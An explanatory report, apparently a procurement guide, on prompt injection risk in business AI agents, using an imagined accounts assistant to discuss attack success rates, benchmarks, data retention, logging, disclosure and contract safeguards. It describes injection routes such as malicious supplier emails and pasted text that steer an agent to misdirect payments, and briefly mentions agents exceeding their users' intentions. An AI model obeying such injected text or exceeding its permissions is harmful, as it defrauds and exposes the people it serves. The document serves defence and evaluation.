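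The problem can also look smaller when measured by the share of attempts that succeed than by the share of scenarios an attacker breaks at least once. Against Opus 5 in coding, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but the attacker broke 13 of the 40 scenarios. Probes reduced that to four. The share of attempts better describes the risk from an attacker who can send only one email, while the share of scenarios is closer to the risk from one who can keep trying.

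Both measures are imprecise when there are few scenarios. The attacker succeeded in 11 coding scenarios against Mythos 5 with probes on and eight with them off. The probes inspect tool results, which seems unlikely to help an attacker, so chance is the most likely explanation for the difference. In the computer-use test, one scenario accounts for seven percentage points.

Anthropic describes these tests as deliberately generous to the attacker, because a real criminal usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. The argument is fair for a system that one company has built for itself, but weaker for a product that a criminal can also buy and practise on.

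Earlier Claude system cards included a live bug bounty, in which outsiders attacked the latest model directly. Anthropic was still setting one up for Opus 5 when it published that model's card. The bounty's results would help to fill the gap left by the coding test, whose attacker had practised on older models.

Comparing scores from different cards is riskier than comparing models within one card. No coding attack succeeded against Opus 4.6 in February, but in July the attacker succeeded in 7% of attempts against the newer Opus 4.8, or 17% without extended thinking. A stronger attacker probably explains the increase better than a weaker model does. If a provider reports a new low in attack success for its latest model, the manufacturer should look for the old model's score on the same version of the test.

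### The claim that Opus 5 solved browser injection

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on an attack success rate of 0% across 129 scenarios. That figure matches the system card, but only for Opus 5 with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attackers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts and in 11 of the 129 scenarios. With extended thinking off, they succeeded in 15 scenarios.

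The headline is also misleading because most of the protection came from the safeguards around the model. The attackers had broken more than half the scenarios against both Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 without safeguards, but with auto mode on they had succeeded only once in 1,290 attempts against Opus 4.8 and never against Mythos 5. Opus 5 by itself was a large improvement on Opus 4.8, but a company that used it without those safeguards wouldn't get the headline result.

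Some of Anthropic's own customers may not get its safest setup either. Claude Cowork always runs the probes, but a user can work without auto mode. Anthropic left that configuration out of the browser test to compare the model alone with the safest setup. The attack success rate with probes but no auto mode is presumably between 0% and 3.70%, and a company whose staff use Cowork that way should ask Anthropic for the figure.

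Zero successes in 129 scenarios is also limited evidence. If the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent encounters, the true share that an attacker could break within ten attempts could still be as high as 2.3%, at the 95% confidence level. But Anthropic selected the scenarios rather than sampling them at random, using attacks by professional testers in environments it had kept out of training. Those are good choices for a hard test, but they can't show what would happen if skilled attackers spent months working specifically on auto mode.

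The result is still impressive, and a browser agent with this protection looks much safer than one from a year earlier. But it doesn't show that prompt injection is solved. That would require outside attackers who know how the safeguards work to fail after many attempts against the complete product. Anthropic still calls prompt injection one of its highest priorities.

The same table doesn't show how often auto mode interrupted ordinary tasks, so a buyer can't tell from this test how much work is lost in achieving the 0%. Anthropic has published a low rate of wrongly blocked actions for coding work, but browsing involves different actions, so that rate may not apply.

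### A weakness that the usual tests miss

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) described the model as more resistant to prompt injection than Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 supports this, with similar or better performance on every prompt injection test it reports. But the card's summary states that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions.

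Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists as a problem that the model follows instructions inside pasted text, and recommends marking that text in the user's message. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) says the model has become more resistant to injection through web pages and tools, but less resistant to injection through text that staff paste in.

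Both findings can be true because Anthropic's Opus 5 card defines a prompt injection as a malicious instruction hidden in tool results. Pasted text arrives in the user's message, where the model has learned to follow instructions. A test that places every injection in a tool result therefore can't detect a weakness to malicious instructions in pasted text.

This could easily affect the manufacturer. Suppose a supplier emails an invoice query to a buyer in another department, who pastes it into a chat with the accounts assistant and asks what to do. The assistant's software marks the supplier's words as the buyer's. Safeguards that treat the user's messages as trusted, such as CaMeL's planner and auto mode's checking model, could then be misled too.

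The vendor could provide a separate box for pasted documents so that its software can mark them as untrusted. As with spotlighting, marking alone does not guarantee protection, so any payment that follows would still need a policy check.

Products that combine several models create another gap. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 largely matched Anthropic's leading models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, mostly when operating a graphical interface.

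Pogorelec also reports that Haiku 5.5 can work as a coding assistant under Opus 5.5. A vendor could truthfully advertise a product as running on Opus 5.5 even if Haiku 5.5, the cheaper model, reads most of the untrusted content. The manufacturer would then need the injection rate for Haiku 5.5 as well.

### FrontierBreach

PromptArmor, the company that demonstrated the leak from Claude Cowork, has built a benchmark called *FrontierBreach*, which tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The attacker's goals include stealing data, deploying ransomware and manipulating systems without permission. PromptArmor's software generates the attacks from sequences its researchers have found in real products.

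PromptArmor claims leading attack success rates on the best models from every provider. It also describes FrontierBreach as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, a zero rate for Carbon on another benchmark reflects that benchmark's attacks, and a buyer shouldn't conclude that the model is immune.

FrontierBreach and Gray Swan's benchmark are likely to give different attack success rates, and even to rank models differently. Gray Swan's testers kept attacks that worked across many models, so their benchmark measures resistance to broadly effective attacks. PromptArmor emphasises high success against the strongest models, which favours attacks that exploit those models' remaining weaknesses. Its long tasks also give an agent more material to read and more steps in which to go wrong. Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 ranked in opposite orders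 on two of Anthropic's own tests, so a different order on two companies' benchmarks would not be surprising.

A buyer can't average a FrontierBreach rate with a Gray Swan rate, or use the first to correct the second. FrontierBreach is probably closer to the accounts assistant's work, because it involves multi-step office tasks. Government institutes and competing developers contributed to Gray Swan's benchmark, so it depends less on one company's choices.

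High attack rates are good for PromptArmor's business of assessing the risk of AI suppliers, while model providers benefit from low ones. These interests affect which tests a company runs and publishes, though they don't make its figures false. Rates from several testers with different interests are more useful than a rate from any one tester.

### What should come with the figure

Suppose the vendor of the accounts assistant writes that its product "blocks 99.8% of prompt injections". This could be Opus 5's Gray Swan result for a single attempt, restated as a success. In that case it describes a model without the vendor's prompt, tools or checks, facing attacks that nobody designed for an accounts department. Before giving the number any weight, the manufacturer needs some details:

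- **The system that the testers attacked.** This means the exact model version and its thinking setting, any smaller models that read documents, and the tools and permissions involved. The vendor should state which safeguards were on and whether the manufacturer's own contract includes them.
- **The route the malicious text took.** Emails, contracts, tool descriptions, images and pasted text may each give a different rate, and an average can hide a bad one.
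- **The number of scenarios and attempts.** The vendor should give the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios that an attacker broke at least once. It should measure both at more than one attempt count.
- **The attacker.** A buyer needs to know who wrote the attacks and when, how many different techniques they used, and whether the attackers could revise them after seeing this product's responses.
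- **The meaning of success.** For this assistant, a useful definition would include a changed account number, a leaked price and a false report that an invoice matches. An action that the software held for human approval should have its own count.
- **The effect on ordinary work.** The test should include legitimate invoices, with the share that the assistant completed and the share that the safeguards wrongly stopped.
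- **The tester's interests.** The vendor should say who ran the test, who paid for it and whether the tester could publish a bad result.

The raw counts are also useful because they help readers judge how precise a percentage is. In the imagined test of 200 malicious emails, six led to a payment, a rate of 3%. If those emails were a random sample of possible attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 6%. If none of the 200 had worked, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%.

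The vendor should also describe the attacks that worked. If all six emails changed the account number, checking it against the supplier's record would stop them all. If the six emails used unrelated techniques, the same 3% would mean six problems to fix, and probably more that the testers didn't find.

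## What providers store, what customers can see, and what happens after an incident

The testers who sent 200 malicious emails to the accounts assistant knew which email had caused each payment, because they had written them all. After a real attack, the manufacturer would have to work that out from records, some of which may no longer exist. If the steel supplier complains in March that its January invoice is unpaid, the manufacturer has to find out what the assistant read in January, what it sent to the payment system and who approved it.

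The records are also a liability. They contain suppliers' prices and bank details, and a thief could steal any extra copy or a court could order a company to keep it.

### Where the copies go

A supplier's email can reach the model provider several times during one task, because the vendor's software resends earlier messages after every tool call. How long the provider keeps the email depends on which features the vendor uses. The retention periods below come from three Anthropic pages: *API and data retention*, *How long do you store my organization's data?* and *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*.

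| What Anthropic holds | How long it keeps it |
|---|---|
| Prompts and answers sent through its API | Up to 30 days |
| Prompt cache, which saves the model from processing the same text twice | In memory, until the cache expires |
| Batch jobs | 29 days |
| Data from code that runs on Anthropic's servers | Up to 30 days |
| Uploaded files | Until the customer deletes them or they reach a set expiry date |
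| Transcripts from Claude Managed Agents, its hosted agent service | Until the customer deletes them |
| Chats in Claude Enterprise | Indefinitely, unless the customer sets a limit of at least 30 days |
| Chats that safety software flags as breaking the rules | Up to two years, and up to seven for the software's scores |
| Feedback, such as a thumbs-down, with the data attached to it | Five years |

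Anthropic is inconsistent about the first row. On its privacy page, it promises deletion within 30 days, while its developer documentation states that it doesn't retain conversation content by default, except for certain powerful models. Both can be true if 30 days is an upper limit, but a buyer should ask for the actual period.

A retention limit on Claude Enterprise chats may also delete less than an administrator expects. Opening an old chat restarts its retention period. Chats inside a project follow the project's limit instead, and Anthropic keeps projects indefinitely by default. A company could set a 30-day limit for chats and still have years of them in its projects.

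Other companies hold copies too. The vendor may keep the conversation history and the assistant's memory. The mail server keeps what the assistant sent, and the payment system keeps whatever the assistant typed in the reference field. A website may record the addresses an agent requests. Some copies are local, since Anthropic's Claude Code can store sessions on a programmer's own computer for up to 30 days. If the manufacturer promises a supplier that it will delete the supplier's data, it has to deal with all of these copies.

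### What providers promise businesses

Anthropic and OpenAI offer business customers broadly similar terms. The OpenAI column draws on the company's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) and *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| API prompts and answers | Deletes them within 30 days | Removes them from its logs after 30 days |
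| Enterprise chat product | Customer can set a limit | Customer's administrators control the period |
| Zero retention | For approved customers, on some API features and Claude Code | For eligible API customers |
| What it may still keep under zero retention | Flagged content, and anything the law requires | Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material |
| Training on business data | Only with express permission | Only if the customer opts in |
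| Encryption keys that the customer controls | Available to eligible organisations | In development in August 2026, for content that OpenAI stores |

OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* adds that qualifying organisations can configure how long OpenAI keeps their data. Neither provider offers zero retention to everyone who asks, so a small company may not qualify.

Whether a provider can train its models on company data is the simplest item to settle, as long as employees use the company's account. If a clerk has allowed training on a personal Claude account and pastes an invoice into it, Anthropic can keep the chat for five years, according to its *Updates to our consumer terms*.

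A customer-controlled encryption key protects stored copies of a prompt but not the prompt while the provider processes it, because its software has to read the prompt to answer it.

It is easy to confuse where data is stored with where it is processed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* offers US-only processing for 1.1 times the usual price. This option determines where the model runs, but a buyer also has to ask where the logs are stored.

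Amazon, Google and Microsoft resell Claude, and the data terms vary with the route:

| How the vendor gets Claude | Who processes the data | What happens to retained data |
|---|---|---|
| From Anthropic, or through Claude Platform on AWS | Anthropic | Anthropic handles it |
| Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | It stays in Amazon's cloud |
| Google Cloud, Google-managed | Google | It stays in Google's cloud |
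| Google Cloud, Anthropic-managed | Anthropic | It follows the same policy as Anthropic's own API |
| Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | The customer sets retention for each Azure subscription |

A vendor that says its product "runs on Google Cloud" has therefore not told the manufacturer which company handles its suppliers' emails. These terms apply only to Claude. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot have their own terms, so the manufacturer would have to ask Google or Microsoft the same questions.

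None of these settings separates one customer's data from another's while the provider is processing it. The ChatGPT flaw that let data pass between accounts through a shared internal service would have been just as serious for a company with a short retention period. To assess separation, a buyer needs to ask which caches, files and services customers share, and whether anyone has tested the boundaries between them.

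### What zero retention leaves out

Zero data retention means the provider doesn't store a prompt or answer after returning the answer. Anthropic applies this only to certain features, and the MCP connector, which links Claude to outside tools through Anthropic's servers, isn't one of them. If the vendor has a zero-retention agreement but uses the connector to reach the payment system, Anthropic keeps the data under its standard policy.

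Anthropic's API doesn't block a request that uses an ineligible feature. Anthropic treats the request as the customer's choice to exclude that data from the agreement, although the programmer who made the choice may never have read the agreement. The API does reject most such requests under the arrangement for US health data. The vendor could build the same check into its own software.

Anthropic also enables zero retention separately for each organisation, so a new subsidiary with its own account doesn't inherit it. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* warns that the agreement doesn't cover developers who sign in to Claude Code with a personal account or another organisation's key. Administrators can force developers to log in through the right organisation.

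Even for eligible features, Anthropic can keep a flagged session for up to two years. It also keeps the results from its safety classifiers. A malicious email could conceivably trigger this retention if its text resembled misuse, and Anthropic would then also keep the supplier contract in the same context window.

### The terms for Claude Fable 5.2

Zero retention got harder to obtain in June 2026, when Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention for its most powerful models, which it calls Covered Models. They include Fable 5.2, which it released in November. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks are visible only across many requests, as when somebody rewords a forbidden request, hundreds of times if necessary, until the model complies. A provider can't compare requests if it discards each one immediately.

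By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. If software flags content, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it. A log records each time they do, and they can't alter it. Eligible customers can get their own record of this access.

Anthropic admitted that its data-logging requirement could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Competitors didn't follow, and on 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, a system meant to detect patterns across requests while keeping zero retention. In September Anthropic announced something similar, which it described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

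Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in public beta. It works like this:

1. Prompts and answers go into storage in the customer's own cloud account. After the transfer, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy.
2. Automated systems search a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. On Amazon Bedrock and Google-managed deployments, the cloud provider runs them.
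3. If they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. It contains no prompts or answers.
4. The customer's staff look up the conversations in their own storage and decide what to do.

Customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review are separate options, and the customer has to turn on each one. A company using Enterprise Frontier Safeguards could therefore have the logs in its own account while Anthropic's reviewers can still look at flagged content. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays its cloud provider for storage and data transfer. Microsoft Foundry customers can't use the system yet.

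During the transition, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with ordinary zero retention. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits this exemption to customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic can withdraw the exemption. The vendor sells the accounts assistant to others, so the vendor's exemption might not cover the manufacturer. Some vendors may pass zero retention on to their customers under terms agreed with Anthropic, so the manufacturer should ask whether its vendor does.

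OpenAI's system differs in what the provider and the customer can see. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them, for example by restricting an account, but its staff don't see the content, even after it is flagged. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversation with OpenAI if it wants to appeal. OpenAI planned to begin the rollout in September and publish a technical paper. A buyer would need that paper to judge whether the design supports these promises.

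Neither system is a substitute for injection defences. Anthropic's system looks for things like attempts to develop cyberweapons, but an injected instruction to pay £19,000 to the wrong account would look much like routine bookkeeping. Pogorelec reports that the system can also detect agents that go beyond their users' intentions, but the examples involve agents breaking into databases and outside systems.

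### The court order that stopped OpenAI deleting data

Deletion promises usually have an exception for legal duties. In 2025 that exception applied to many of OpenAI's customers at once.

The New York Times sued OpenAI in late 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. In May 2025 a federal court in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies*, the court refused days later to reconsider or narrow the order. OpenAI normally removed deleted ChatGPT conversations and API content within 30 days, but now had to keep them indefinitely.

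The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, and API customers without a zero-retention agreement. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or zero-retention API traffic. Team was a business plan, so buying a business plan didn't guarantee exemption. If the accounts assistant had used OpenAI's API without a zero-retention agreement, the order would have covered the manufacturer's data too, even though the manufacturer had no contract with OpenAI and wasn't a party to the lawsuit.

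OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported that Judge Ona Wang's order of 9 October put into effect an agreement between the two sides. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It also had to keep preserving outputs from certain accounts that the two sides had agreed on, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025).

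On 22 October OpenAI wrote that it was storing limited user data from April to September 2025, and that only a small legal and security team could access it. A conversation that an American user deleted in May could therefore still exist in October.

Zero retention protected customers here because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve. A promise to delete data later is weaker, because a court can order the provider to keep the data before the deletion date. Data that a customer places in a stateful feature, such as file storage, is still stored on the provider's servers, even if a zero-retention agreement covers the customer's other traffic.

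### What an investigator needs

Short retention makes investigation harder. To find out why the steel supplier's money went elsewhere, an investigator needs to know what the assistant read and did:

| Record | What it helps to establish | Who is best placed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| The retrieved text, as the model received it | Whether the email contained an instruction or just false bank details | Application vendor |
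| Each tool call with its arguments, and the result | Which account number the assistant submitted, and when it first appeared | Application vendor and payment system |
| The identity and permissions in use | Whether the assistant acted as the clerk or under its own account | Payment system |
| Approvals, with what the screen showed | Whether the clerk could have noticed the wrong account | Application vendor |
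| The model version, settings and system prompt | Whether the current product has the same weakness | Application vendor |

A link to the original document isn't enough to show what the agent read. An attacker can change a web page after the agent has read it, and the clerk may have deleted the email. Even an intact email may differ from the text that entered the context window if the software removed its formatting.

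The log should contain the original output, because rerunning the task can't reliably reproduce it. A model can respond differently to the same input, and the vendor may have switched to a newer version since January.

The application vendor appears most often in the table because its software assembles the context window and receives the tool calls, so it can record both even if the model provider stores nothing. It can't fully record steps that happen on the model provider's servers, such as a series of web searches, unless the model provider returns the details.

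An injected instruction saved in a log can still manipulate an AI assistant that reads it. If an investigator asks an assistant to summarise the log, that assistant should have no tools that could send data or move money.

### What agent logs record and omit

Anthropic offers two main sources of records for its own agents. The Compliance API lets administrators and security software retrieve activity records and, for some products, full conversations. Customers can also receive a live stream of events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting records of software activity.

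| | Compliance API session record | OpenTelemetry events from Cowork |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, answers and tool content | Yes | Depends on the content settings |
| User's identity | Verified user ID and email address | |
| Approvals | | Whether the user approved, the user rejected, or existing permissions allowed the action |
| Model used | | Yes, for each request |
| Link between steps | Session and message IDs | One ID for everything that followed from a prompt |

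The blanks mark details that Anthropic doesn't mention in its short descriptions of these records, *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* and *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*. Judging by those descriptions, an investigator would want both the transcripts and the events, because a transcript could show which account number an agent used, while the events would show whether a person had approved the call.

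At launch, Anthropic's session records did not cover Claude Code on the web, Claude Code accessed through the developer platform, or sessions on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. They also omit local sessions run under zero retention, so a company that chooses zero retention for its most sensitive work has no transcripts of that work unless it keeps its own.

Anthropic's *Visibility*, a training course for administrators, warns that the system captures some records only while the Compliance API is on, including transcripts of Cowork and Claude Code sessions on employees' machines. Nobody can later recover these records for a period when it was off. The manufacturer should turn on logging before it gives staff access, and certainly before it connects a payment tool.

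These session records help with Anthropic's own products, but for the accounts assistant, the manufacturer depends on the vendor. Anthropic's *Audit Claude Platform activity with the Compliance API* (2026) describes audit logs of user activity and configuration changes for companies that build on its models. Those logs belong to the vendor's account and might show that a vendor employee changed a setting. The manufacturer would still need the vendor's own log to learn which email preceded a payment.

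### Keeping logs without giving them to the provider

An investigation may need logs from several months earlier. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could leak data through an image in an answer. Aim Security reported it in January 2025 and published it in June. A customer that read about it in June and kept logs for 30 days would have had no record of the first four months after the report.

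Longer retention at the provider would help the investigator but leave suppliers' bank details on another company's servers. If the manufacturer keeps the logs in its own storage, the provider can delete its copies quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI reached the same compromise for safety monitoring. The manufacturer can also choose the storage region, hold the encryption keys and decide who can read the logs.

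The manufacturer doesn't have to keep all its records for the same length of time. It might keep a short entry for each tool call, with the time, user, tool, payee and model version, for several years. It could delete the full text of emails and contracts after six or twelve months. That would preserve evidence about most payments, but an investigator who found a leak after the text was deleted might never learn what caused it.

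Anthropic's default retention periods are much longer. It keeps the Compliance API's activity feed for six years, and transcripts of local sessions for the same period unless the organisation has set a finite limit. Customers should consider this before turning on the API to investigate incidents, because they could unintentionally create a six-year archive of confidential conversations on Anthropic's servers.

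If the manufacturer holds the logs, it is responsible for protecting them. The assistant's account should be able to add entries but not read or change old ones, because a hijacked assistant could otherwise leak the archive or erase the evidence. A court could also order the manufacturer to preserve its logs, but the manufacturer would then at least know about the order and could contest it.

### How customers learn about flaws

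Security teams track software flaws by their CVE numbers, which come from a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. Large software companies usually assign the numbers for their own products, so they often decide whether a flaw gets one.

With ordinary software, the number helps customers find machines that need an update. A hosted product has no update for them to install, but the number is still a public record that gives them a reason to check their logs for the period when the product was vulnerable.

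EchoLeak got a CVE number even though customers had nothing to install.

The flaws that let Guan and colleagues hijack three agents on GitHub got no CVE numbers or public advisories, according to Daily AI Bites' *The Hidden Security Crisis in AI Agents* (2026). Anthropic paid a bounty of $100, Google paid an undisclosed amount, and GitHub paid $500 after first dismissing the report. Daily AI Bites is a newsletter and a weak source for the exact sums, but The Next Web also reported that the companies paid bounties and kept quiet.

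EchoLeak got the publicity, but customers could do nothing about it. An advisory about the GitHub agents would have been more useful, because those agents ran in workflows that customers had set up with their own keys. Customers could have reduced the agents' permissions, updated old versions and replaced any key that might have leaked. Anthropic did change its documentation, but a team that had already installed the agent had little reason to read it again.

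Vendors can argue that prompt injection doesn't always suit a CVE, which works best for a specific flaw that a company can fix. EchoLeak fit that description because it involved specific gaps in Microsoft's filters. But if a model can sometimes be fooled by text, every product that uses it has that weakness, and assigning a separate CVE number to each successful wording would soon make the catalogue useless. GitHub classed its case as a known limitation of the architecture.

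The argument doesn't justify silence about the GitHub agents, because their tools and access to secrets were design choices in particular products. Anthropic and Google both changed theirs in response. A sensible test for requiring a customer advisory would be whether changing the product or the customer's settings would reduce the risk, regardless of whether the flaw gets a CVE number.

Bug bounties don't fill this gap, because they pay researchers for telling the vendor but don't oblige the vendor to tell anyone else. A report doesn't guarantee a repair either. Rehberger had reported the flaw behind the Claude Cowork leak before PromptArmor demonstrated it. Buyers should ask a vendor with a bounty programme whether it accepts prompt injection reports, how many it has paid for and which of them it disclosed to customers.

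### Notice after an attack

The manufacturer can't learn from a warning about a flaw whether anyone has exploited that flaw against it. For its Covered Models, Anthropic promises breach notification under each organisation's agreement and data processing addendum, the part of the contract that covers personal data. The manufacturer has no such agreement with Anthropic, so any notice would go to the vendor, which would have to pass it on.

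Many injection attacks might not trigger a notice. If a supplier's email causes the assistant to pay a thief, the model has produced a tool call and the payment system has accepted valid credentials. No equipment has failed, and nobody has broken into Anthropic's servers or the vendor's. A duty to report a "security breach" could easily be read to exclude this, even though the manufacturer has lost £19,000.

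The provider may not know about the attack either. Under zero retention, it has no stored conversation to examine, and a monitoring system designed to detect cyberattacks may not flag a routine payment. The payment operator, the vendor and the manufacturer are each more likely to notice an account number that doesn't match the supplier's record.

Unlike any single customer, the vendor can see attacks on all its customers. If a malicious email hijacks the assistant at one company, the same criminal may already have written to a manufacturer that uses the same assistant. A quick warning from the vendor with the date, the affected tool and the signs to look for would let the manufacturer search its logs and suspend automatic payments.

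## Writing the safeguards into contracts and procurement tests

If the vendor of the accounts assistant promises only "industry-standard security", the manufacturer will struggle to show a breach of contract when £19,000 goes to a thief, because no standard specifies how often an assistant may follow instructions in a stranger's email. The manufacturer needs promises it can check, such as one that the payment system will block payments to any account missing from the supplier record.

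### Rules and rates

A vendor can promise some safeguards without exception because ordinary code or company policy enforces them, but it can promise resistance to injection only as a rate, because that depends on how a model responds. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same distinction between deterministic and probabilistic controls. It advises against relying on detection alone, but accepts that strict rules alone may reduce usefulness too much.

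| A vendor can promise as a rule | A vendor can promise only as a rate |
|---|---|
| Nobody trains a model on the manufacturer's data | How often a malicious email changes what the assistant does |
| The assistant can't contact an unlisted address | How many disguised secrets a scanner catches |
| The payment system refuses accounts outside the supplier record | How many legitimate invoices the filters wrongly stop |
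| A payment credential expires after an hour | How many bad requests a clerk notices |

A single exception breaks a rule, whether an attack or a programming mistake caused it. Rules still need testing, because they can have gaps like those EchoLeak got through in Microsoft's rules restricting links and images. They also need careful wording, because a list of permitted addresses cannot fully enforce a vendor's promise that "no data will leak".

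One wrong payment doesn't show that the vendor has broken a rate. If it promised that at most 1% of malicious emails would succeed, the one that succeeded may belong to that 1%. The contract therefore has to include an agreed test with a pass mark, and the size of the test matters:

| Test | Pass mark | Chance that a product with a true rate of 1% passes | Chance that a product with a true rate of 3% passes |
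|---|---|---|---|
| 200 attempts | At most 4 successes | 95% | 28% |
| 1,000 attempts | At most 15 successes | 95% | Less than 1% |

With 200 attempts, a product three times worse than promised would pass more than a quarter of the time. These figures hold only if the attempts are independent, so testers need many different scenarios. A thousand variations on one email would be a much weaker test than the table suggests.

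### The requirements

| Requirement | Who can deliver it | Evidence to accept | How to test it | Known limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injection results for each surface (rate) | Provider for the model, vendor for the product | Raw counts for emails, contracts, images and pasted text, with the number of attempts | Specialists attack the whole product and revise their attacks | Results go out of date when the model or tools change |
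| Permission-aware retrieval (rule) | Vendor | A design in which the search removes forbidden files before the model sees anything | A warehouse worker's test account asks about steel prices | Files with overly broad permissions can still leak |
| Outbound restrictions (rule) | Vendor, and provider for tools on its servers | The list of permitted destinations, accounts and operations | Testers try to send dummy data to an unlisted address, and to a stranger's account on a listed service | A listed recipient can still get the wrong data |
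| Narrow, short-lived credentials (rule) | Tool operator and vendor | Each credential's permissions and expiry time | An administrator cancels a permission during a task and checks that the next call fails | A hijacked agent can misuse what it holds |
| Checks on payee and amount (rule) | Payment operator or vendor | The written rule, and a list of who can edit supplier records | Testers submit forbidden payments directly, without the model | An inflated amount within the limit gets through |
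| Approval for consequential actions (rule) | Vendor builds it, customer chooses the actions | A setting the model can't change, and a screen that shows the account on record | Testers mix altered requests with ordinary ones and count how many staff approve | People approve bad requests |
| Exportable logs (rule) | Vendor | A complete export from one task | An investigator explains a payment using only the export | Steps on the provider's servers may be missing |
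| Retention limits (rule) | Provider and vendor | The period for every feature the product uses | The customer deletes a test record and asks each company to confirm | A court can order a company to keep data |
| No training on customer data (rule) | Provider and vendor | A contract term that binds both | The customer can't test this from outside | Personal accounts and feedback may have different terms |
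| Notice of changes to models, tools and subcontractors (rule) | Vendor | Version numbers in the logs | The customer compares the logs with the notices | Urgent fixes may come before the notice |
| Incident notice (rule) | Vendor, with the provider's help | A definition that covers injected instructions and misdirected payments | Both companies run a drill | Nobody can report an attack that nobody noticed |
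| Right to test (rule) | Vendor, with the provider's permission where needed | Written permission and a test environment | The customer uses it before signing | The test environment may differ from the live product |
| Emergency stop (rule) | Vendor and customer | A switch that the customer controls | Staff use it during a batch of dummy payments and count how many still go out | It can't recall leaked data |

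The credentials test comes from a scenario in the joint guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies. In it, a customer support agent keeps relying on permission decisions it stored at startup. An attacker who has taken over the agent's scheduling tool can therefore use account functions that should require a fresh check each time, and then reaches billing and refunds. A product can fail this way even if its list of permissions is sensible.

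Notice of a model change is worth negotiating because the risk can more than double between versions of the same model. The vendor should rerun the agreed test before it switches and give the manufacturer the results. The vendor can't promise to keep an old model forever, since the provider may retire it. The manufacturer therefore also needs the right to turn off the payment tool or end the contract if the new version fails the test.

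Procurement tests should also cover logs. In October, Goli (2026) argued in *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer About Every AI* that security teams often know what an agent is allowed to do but may be unable to prove what it did. A vendor's list of logged fields doesn't show whether the logs can provide that proof. A better test is to give the exported logs to somebody who didn't watch the task and ask them where a detail, such as an account number, came from.

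### Running the acceptance test

The customer's right to test has to be in writing. Attacking a live service without permission could breach the service's terms or break computer misuse laws, and might disrupt other customers. The test traffic also goes to the model provider, which may mistake it for real misuse, so the vendor should clear the test with the provider first.

The manufacturer could run the test in this order:

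1. The vendor sets up a copy of the assistant with its normal settings, invented suppliers and a payment system that moves no money.
2. The assistant processes a month of ordinary invoices. These include awkward but honest cases, such as a supplier that has changed banks. Staff count the invoices it completes and the ones the safeguards wrongly stop.
3. Testers send forbidden requests straight to the payment system and the outgoing email filter, as if the model had already obeyed an attacker.
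4. Specialist testers attack the whole product through every surface that outsiders can write to.
5. Somebody who took no part investigates one successful attack from the logs.

The third step is the cheapest and probably the best value. It requires no statistics or skill in writing injections, because every forbidden request should fail. It can also reveal missing safeguards that test emails alone would not. If the model resists every email, the tester never learns whether the payment check works.

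Buyers should run the ordinary invoices more than once. The agencies note that an agent can act differently when its instructions appear identical, so one month without problems is weak evidence that it will keep working correctly.

### What official and industry guidance recommends

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies published in May 2026 is the closest thing to an official list of requirements for AI agents, and a buyer could copy much of it into a contract. The agencies want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They recommend an approved list of tools and versions, credentials issued only when a privileged action needs them, and a way to return to an earlier version that behaved well. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges or writing to the logs, so the software around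 the agent would have to record each step.

The agencies don't give a pass mark. They consider evaluation methods for agents so immature that reliable validation is "nearly impossible", which is a reason to give more weight to rules than to test scores. They also recommend starting an agent with little access and adding more as evidence accumulates. The accounts assistant, for example, could prepare payments for several months before it is allowed to release any.

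*Back to the Future*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), warns against sharing a person's login with an agent, giving it long-lived keys and relying too heavily on human approval. It points to existing technical standards that a buyer can ask about by name. Rich Authorization Requests allow a credential to describe a specific permission, such as one payment to one supplier. Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a credential to the program that holds it, so a stolen copy doesn't work on its own. NIST also warns that tools can use MCP's requests for more input to ask people for passwords. The manufacturer could require that the assistant never pass on such a request.

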